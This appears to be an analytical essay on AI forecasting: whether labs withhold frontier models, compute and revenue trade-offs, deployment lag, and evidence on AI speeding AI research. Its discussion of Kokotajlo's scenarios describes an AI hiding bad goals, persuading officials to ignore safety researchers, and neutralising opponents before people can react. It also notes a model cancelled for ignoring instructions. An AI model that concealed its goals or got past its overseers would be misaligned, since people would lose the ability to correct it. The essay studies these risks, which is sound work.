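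If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its research computing to serving customers, and had earned as much per dollar of computing as it already did from them, its revenue would have been about $4 billion, or 25%, higher. The real gain would probably have been smaller because the extra customers might have paid less, though Anthropic says that demand exceeded its capacity. Its managers apparently thought this part of the research was worth billions of dollars in lost sales.

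Dylan Patel estimates that the leading laboratories use 50% of their computing power for research, 10% for developing finished models and 40% for customers. This split is close to Anthropic's if free users count as customers. In an interview around August 2026, he said he expected the customers' share to keep falling, and thought it had already been falling for about three months. His evidence was that Anthropic kept adding chips while its revenue grew more slowly.

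We would expect a falling share from the example above, but it doesn't prove that anyone is hiding a system. Researchers also use chips to test new ideas on small models, and a company preparing next quarter's product would divide its chips in much the same way as one that never planned to sell. Still, training a model in secret seems easy. Dylan Patel says the main training run for Claude Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, and that most of Anthropic's computing power was going to other research.

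### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. He told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, the company said it would release no products until it had developed superintelligence.

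Investors still funded SSI, whose valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion in early 2025, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue. On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment and promised SSI access to its newest chips, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. Xataka's figures put SSI's total funding at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives $7 billion. Globes expects Nvidia to get its money back through chip sales.

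SSI's fundraising is good evidence that a company can raise billions without selling anything. But all the money it has raised would pay for only about five months of Anthropic's computing at its early 2026 rate. If powerful AI needs enormous training runs, SSI can't afford many of them without revenue or more investors. If it needs very little computing power, as Byrnes expects, SSI already has plenty of money.

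Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that AI was returning to an age of research because today's models generalise much worse than people do, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. If he is right, SSI may have sold nothing because it had nothing worth selling, in which case it gave up no revenue.

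The plan to wait was under strain by August 2026. Globes reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and one of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI would launch its first model within days. Sutskever said nothing. The model was rumoured to learn from new material as it reads, which is similar to the learning on the job that Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI lacks. Investors have reason to talk up their own company, and the rumours are weak evidence. But if Baker and the rumours were right, SSI was about to sell its breakthrough instead of holding it back.

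### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos, from general sale. It was the first model the company publicly judged too risky to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. Mythos had found thousands of serious software security flaws, 99% of which were still unfixed. It produced a working attack on the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for its predecessor, according to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

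About 50 organisations got access to the preview version. Anthropic also gave away $100 million in credits, so it may have earned little from these users at first. Safety was not its only reason for limiting access. According to AllMind's summary, the model was also very expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing power. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

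On June 9, Anthropic published a safety report on two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about two months after announcing the restricted model they succeeded. By August, it was selling Fable 5 to customers. Dylan Patel said that month that the best model in the world had been trained in February. If he meant Mythos, Anthropic introduced its successors about four months after training it.

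Some limits remained. Dylan Patel complained that Anthropic had "neutered" Mythos, so customers couldn't use it to make AI models run more efficiently. If he is right, Anthropic blocked a use that would especially help competing AI companies. He also said that Anthropic was holding back another model, widely believed to be the next version of Mythos.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

On August 7, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Dylan Patel said around that time that even OpenAI's own staff were not using it widely. When a company also holds a model back from its own staff, the delay gives it no hidden research advantage.

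OpenAI started releasing Astra on September 3. It gave access first to a small group of companies in its cybersecurity programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. The model refuses advanced hacking tasks for most users, while trusted security specialists face fewer limits. It scored 100% on one hacking test, compared with 5.5% for an earlier model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. OpenAI withheld this hacking ability from most users but still sold the model for coding, office work and research.

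On September 28, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its Astra model, because it often ignored instructions. The next day it launched a mid-range model at one-fifth of its flagship's price, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by November 19, just over seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Customers could buy the original Astra throughout. A model that ignores instructions is also less useful to OpenAI, so this case is closer to a company cancelling a faulty product than to one keeping its best tool for itself.

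OpenAI's mathematics model is a better example of private use. In September the company announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and on October 6 it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI had therefore used the model for at least several weeks without selling it. The company probably gave up little revenue, because few customers pay for new theorems. The model would not have appeared in AI sales figures, although mathematicians could read its work.

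### Pressures to sell

A company that stops selling still has to pay its bills. Anthropic has signed computing deals worth roughly $800 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. thezvi notes that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay for those five deals for about 15 months. Its share sale could raise up to $100 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which would be enough for a little over two years in total. Both estimates ignore salaries and other costs, but they suggest that the money would last more than a few months.

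Shareholders might object sooner. Dwarkesh Patel asked what investors would say if a laboratory with 20 gigawatts moved a tenth of that power from serving customers to training, giving up perhaps $200 billion a year. Dylan Patel thinks executives and boards would build more advanced AI because they expect it to be more profitable. Anthropic's founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so other shareholders could not easily stop the company from doing this.

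Competition gives laboratories a stronger reason to sell. According to Dylan Patel, they serve customers mainly to pay for more training chips. A company that withholds its best model earns less per megawatt as rivals catch up, so it can't bid as much for the next batch of chips. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

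Competitors also limit how long withholding a model is useful. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without similar safeguards. OpenAI took only three months to release Astra, which it rates as critically capable at hacking, though the two companies' safety tests differ.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, increase the pressure because their developers can't take them back. Dylan Patel says it is easy to rent chips, run the Chinese model Kimi and earn more than the chips cost. Most leading Chinese laboratories have only 100 to 200 megawatts of computing power, while he expects Anthropic to have over 5,000 by the end of 2026, yet the Chinese laboratories' public models are not far behind. If open models trail by six to 12 months and a company withholds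 a system for two years, free equivalents will be available for at least half of that time.

That limit would be weaker if companies agreed to hold back together. On November 30, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI gets, with safeguards before each step up. According to thezvi, Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down but won't do so alone. An agreement could make gaps much longer than any seen so far, though everyone would know about them.

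### How much a gap can hide

Nobody outside the companies knows how much more they would have sold without the delays. The table is based on the assumption that general release of each model would have raised its owner's sales by a fifth.

| Model | Length of delay | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 2 months | About $1.5 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 4 weeks | About $0.6 billion |
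| GPT-6.1 Astra | About 7 weeks | About $1.4 billion |

The total is about $3.5 billion, or 0.003% of world output. The Anthropic figure may be too high, because the company was short of chips and would have had to take some from its other products to run Mythos.

A system good enough to replace office workers would be much more expensive to withhold. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a gigawatt could run the equivalent of a million such workers. At $100,000 each, a laboratory with five gigawatts could earn up to $500 billion a year. A two-month delay would cost it up to $83 billion, about five times Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026.

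Chips also limit how much of the economy a hidden system could transform if it were released. By the same guess, producing $10 trillion a year of office work would take 100 gigawatts. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027. Better chips and algorithms could greatly reduce the power needed, but at present no laboratory could be hiding a system that would be doubling world output if it were released.

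Delaying releases by a few months would also do little to hide a slow takeoff. If AI were making world output grow by 19% a year and every firm started releasing its models four months later, output would be about 6% lower than otherwise, but it would still double in about four years.

Research needs far fewer AI workers. If the laboratory with five gigawatts kept 60% for itself, it could run the equivalent of three million workers, compared with Anthropic's staff of about 5,300. Experiments also need chips, so the real number would be smaller, but even 300,000 would be an enormous research team.

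Dylan Patel expects that in a takeoff Anthropic's best model could be six months ahead of anything on sale, with the company holding it back partly for safety and partly for competitive advantage. He adds that a six-month lead means more when progress is faster. If AI made research inside the company ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress, so a gap like those of 2026 could hide a precursor that mainly speeds up AI research. Forecasts of self-improvement address whether AI can speed up research that much.

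Outsiders might still learn of a powerful research system before it earned anything. Anthropic disclosed its training delay because it was selling shares to the public, while SSI, which is private, can disclose much less. Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could inform the public if they can see unreleased models and report on them.

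## Forecasts in which the profitable period is short

In the third main reply to the profitability argument, precursors exist and sell well, but much better systems arrive before most customers have put the precursors to use. AI could therefore take off before the economy responded, even if a laboratory sold every model as soon as it finished training it. People who hold this view can accept everything Christiano says about investors and buyers. They reject only his last premise, that the weaker systems are in use for long enough to raise world output visibly.

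### Kokotajlo's case against using output

In December 2020, Kokotajlo set out this view in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that world output is a poor guide to the *point of no return*, the moment when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That moment could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it. It could also come years earlier, if weaker AI has already set events on a bad course.

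Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, but they may depend on different abilities, and each follows after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first:

- New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs $1 million a day to run could still be worth the money to a political faction that wants a brilliant adviser.
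- Firms need years to design products, test them and build factories, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- An AI with bad goals doesn't have to conquer anyone. It may only have to persuade officials to go on ignoring the few researchers who think its safety training failed.
- Rival superpowers could keep their best AI off the market.

He adds that if the important skills arrive together, AI will go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, with no warning from economic growth. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy may come before or after the dangerous ones.

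This is a good argument that the two events are only loosely connected. It is weaker evidence about which comes first, because one could also list ways for growth to speed up early. Kokotajlo nevertheless concluded in a later review of his essay that the point of no return will probably come first. Christiano had discussed the essay with him and still expected growth to come first.

One of Kokotajlo's scenarios directly answers the profitability argument. In it, weaker AI systems are extremely profitable and people are already alarmed, but new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. An AI that hides its goals needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. AI progress then explodes, and by the time robots and self-driving cars developed several years earlier are common, far more powerful machines exist. Annual growth in world output jumps from 3% to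 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

That takeoff is fast by Christiano's 2018 test, but Kokotajlo calls it slow. He would judge speed by conditions that help people cope, such as small failures that they can learn from, widespread concern, and several competing projects using different kinds of AI. In his opposite scenario, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At 2,000 hours a year, one such worker costs $20 million a year, so the AI barely affects the economy at first. World output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test, but by then the AI has already got past the people who might have stopped it.

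This dispute is therefore partly about what to measure, since in the first scenario AI revenue would give years of warning and world output none.

### Deployment lag and a moving frontier

How far the economy falls behind depends on the deployment lag and the speed of AI progress. One measure of progress is the length of task that the best AI completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gives that length as an hour and reports that it had been doubling every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

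Suppose typical firms always use the best AI of 18 months ago. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, today's best AI can do tasks 2^(18/7), or about 6, times as long as the AI those firms use. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 2^(18/4), or about 23. So when the best AI can do a 40-hour task, typical firms are using systems that can do tasks of nearly seven hours in the slower case and less than two hours in the faster one. The table gives the ratio for other lags, and for a doubling time of two months, which would result if the pace of progress doubled again.

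| Deployment lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | 512 times |

These ratios measure task length, not economic value. AI that can do only two-hour tasks may still be very useful if people divide their projects into two-hour pieces.

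The gap between a laboratory having an AI capability and firms widely using it can cause takeoff to begin before growth speeds up. Suppose the gap is 18 months, growth speeds up once firms widely use AI that can do month-long tasks, and takeoff begins once a laboratory has AI that can do year-long tasks. A year is 12 times as long as a month, so the laboratory needs about 3.6 doublings of task length to get from one level to the other. If task length doubles every seven months, this takes 25 months, and growth speeds up seven months before takeoff. If it doubles every four months, this takes 14 months, and takeoff begins about four months before growth speeds up. The order changes at a doubling time of about five months.

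Both thresholds and the lag are invented. Firms that already buy AI seem to move to new models within months. With a lag of six months, growth would speed up eight months before takeoff even at the faster pace. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree largely about whether the lag shrinks as quickly as the time between one system and a much better one.

By the same arithmetic, slow adoption is less reassuring than people usually assume. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades. If he is right about business but laboratories keep improving AI every few months, growth will not visibly speed up before any intelligence explosion. Narayanan expects the same bottlenecks to delay harmful effects. Kokotajlo disagrees because he thinks a political or military takeover needs far less cooperation from the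 rest of the world than a new industry does.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI earns a lot of money for about two years before an intelligence explosion. The leading company's annualized revenue grows from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion in 2026. AI then takes over AI research in 2027. The revenue forecast extrapolated from only two data points, OpenAI's revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024.

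The forecast was nevertheless slightly too low. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 at about $20 billion. Anthropic, now the larger company, had passed $55 billion by July 2026. Valuations rose more slowly than in the scenario, where the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

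AI sped up research less than the scenario predicted. The scenario assumed that AI was making algorithmic research about 13% faster in spring 2025 and would make it 50% faster by April 2026. When AI Futures Project graded itself in February 2026, it thought the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only about what it had assumed for early 2025. It explains that it had set the starting figure before METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The speed-up still grew about as fast as predicted, but from a lower level. Across all the quantitative measures, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

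In February, these results favoured Christiano. AI was earning more than the scenario predicted but doing less for AI research, so the profitable period looked likely to be longer. By November, METR had reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the AI Futures Project concluded that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can take over AI research, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

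The group's forecasts have moved by years in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. That three-year shift followed one report, and another report could reverse it. thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

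### Dating takeoff from revenue

The AI Futures Project has also tried to use revenue to predict when the profitable period will end. Its model relies on an estimate of how much effective compute it will take to reach an *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, bases that estimate on two outside measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up research.

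If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, the excess over normal speed is 0.5. In the model, this excess doubles at a roughly constant rate while AI is far from full automation. If it doubles every six months and research is five times as fast at full automation, the excess has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. The full model doesn't fix the speed-up at full automation in advance, and the doublings get shorter as AI approaches full automation.

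Revenue can be extrapolated in a similar way, though the end point is harder to choose. In early 2026, one forecaster started from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion. He expected the leading AI company to earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AI begins to matter more to AI research than people do. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, that would happen between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. This whole range falls within the one Christiano assigned to a fast takeoff.

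The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. The table starts from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion on October 31, 2026, and the lowest growth rate it uses is the company's own from July to October.

| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 3-fold | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
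| 2.4-fold | January 2027 | September 2029 | Spring 2032 |

There are good reasons to doubt tenfold growth. If a company's computing power triples in a year, tenfold revenue growth requires it to earn 3.3 times as much from each chip. Dylan Patel's highest estimate of Anthropic's revenue was $50 million per megawatt, which would have to rise to about $170 million in one year and $550 million in two. If each company's trend continued, Anthropic would also have more than ten times OpenAI's revenue by the end of 2028, but OpenAI would make more money by renting its chips to Anthropic long before then.

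The upper limit of $10 trillion is also doubtful. The forecaster reasoned that if one company earned that much, the whole industry would be earning 50 to 100% of today's world output. But Anthropic's run rate is about 62% of the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI. If the leader kept that share and other sellers stayed small, the industry would earn about $16 trillion, or 14% of world output.

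Critics also called the argument circular. Anthropic could earn $10 trillion a year only if its AI could do most kinds of work, so anyone who assumes the revenue trend will continue that far has already assumed that such AI will exist. One critic compared it to seeing a puppy double in size in a few weeks and predicting that it would become a giant mutant dog. Defenders replied that we know how large dogs get, while nothing we know of prevents AI from taking over most work.

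The charge is partly right, because past revenue is evidence of how quickly AI is becoming useful. But past growth can't show that AI will overcome an obstacle that would also end that growth. For example, someone who thinks AI will never learn on the job should expect revenue to level off, and Anthropic's earlier growth doesn't refute that view.

One defender offered a better version, which considers how soon the revenue arrives as well as how much there is. He accepted that AI slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion a year after spreading through the economy for a decade. But if a company earned that much by 2029, he argued, its AI would have to be a ready replacement for human professionals, because there wouldn't have been time to build new products around more modest systems and reorganise every industry. Revenue of $10 trillion would therefore mean that the profitable period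 had been short if it came in 2029, but would be consistent with a long one if it came in 2036.

### How strong the research loop is

If AI can already improve itself without people, the profitable period is nearly over. The best public evidence on this question comes from a November 5, 2026 report on Anthropic by METR's Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk, who spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

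They found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they attributed most of it to AI. Their broader estimate was an acceleration of about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

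The loop of AI improving AI is not yet self-sustaining, because human researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

According to Lifland, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. In the earlier model of research, that gives a *k* of roughly 0.4, short of the 1 at which each idea leads the AI to one more and progress needs no human help. METR's range for the overall increase in pace, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a *k* of about 0.2 to 0.5.

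If *k* rose from zero to 0.4 in a year and keeps rising at that rate, it will reach 1 around April 2028. Going from 0.5, where AI doubles the researchers' output, to 1 would take 15 months. That is shorter than the 18-month deployment lag in the earlier example, so firms would still be learning to use the research-doubling AI when its successors no longer needed researchers. AI was already helping before October 2025, so starting from zero makes the rise look faster than it was. But *k* could also rise faster than it has so far if AI speeds up its own improvement.

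Anthropic staff using its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's trial in early 2025 showed how unreliable such reports can be, but this one could be accurate and still fit with a twofold acceleration. If AI made half the work of research 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast, because the unchanged half would be a weak link. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. This conclusion matters most for how long the profitable period lasts, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

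The report covers only one company, and its main measure is performance on well-specified tasks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* says METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Statements by other companies are harder to assess. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had an obvious interest in impressing investors when he told them in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed, as therandomarchivist's *2027* reports.

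### Christiano's own dates

In November 2026, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if laboratories don't slow down (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He said the most obvious way he had been wrong was that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated". He shortened his forecast mainly because of METR's findings and AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science research.

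This weakens his 2018 case, even though the error he admitted was about dates. A long run-up is possible only if takeoff comes well after the first lucrative systems. Annual AI revenue passed $10 billion only in 2025, and world output is still growing at its usual pace, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled in 2028, the takeoff would be fast.

A takeoff could still pass the test if output took longer to respond because superintelligence had to build factories and power stations. After two more years of 3% growth, two years of 37% growth would complete a four-year doubling. After three more years of 3% growth, one year of 83% growth would be enough. Even if the one-year doubling followed immediately, the takeoff would count as slow. But if Kokotajlo is right, people could have lost control before the first year of unusually fast growth.

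The interview also discussed why revenue growth was slowing while METR reported that progress had doubled. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so part of the acceleration METR measured was in systems that had earned no revenue. We would expect a widening gap between research and sales if the profitable period were ending. But a few months of slower sales could equally come from competition and falling prices, so this is weak evidence.

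In an online debate, a commenter who has long expected a fast takeoff offered 2:1 odds that Christiano's central predictions, including the four-year doubling, would prove wrong. If the commenter meant to risk $2 to win $1, the bet makes sense for anyone who thinks a fast takeoff has more than a two-in-three chance, the reverse of Christiano's original estimate. The commenter said AI's abilities were growing much faster than the economic value it produced, and expected research automation to widen the gap. He also warned that the details of the bet would be hard to settle.

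### Slowing the frontier

Every forecast here assumes that laboratories keep going at full speed. A deliberate slowdown would give customers time to catch up. In the earlier example with a four-month doubling time and an 18-month lag, a one-year pause between the month-long and year-long levels would mean that growth speeds up eight months before takeoff instead of four months after it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, growth in the scenario is 50% in 2032 and averages 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. If world output followed that path after growing just over 10% a year from 2029 to 2031, it would double in the four years to the end of 2032, and a one-year doubling after that would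 make this a slow takeoff. Faster, Please! finds the economics absurd, but the scenario shows that the AI Futures Project expects a very large economic run-up to superintelligence if governments delay it, and almost no visible run-up if AI is developed at full speed.
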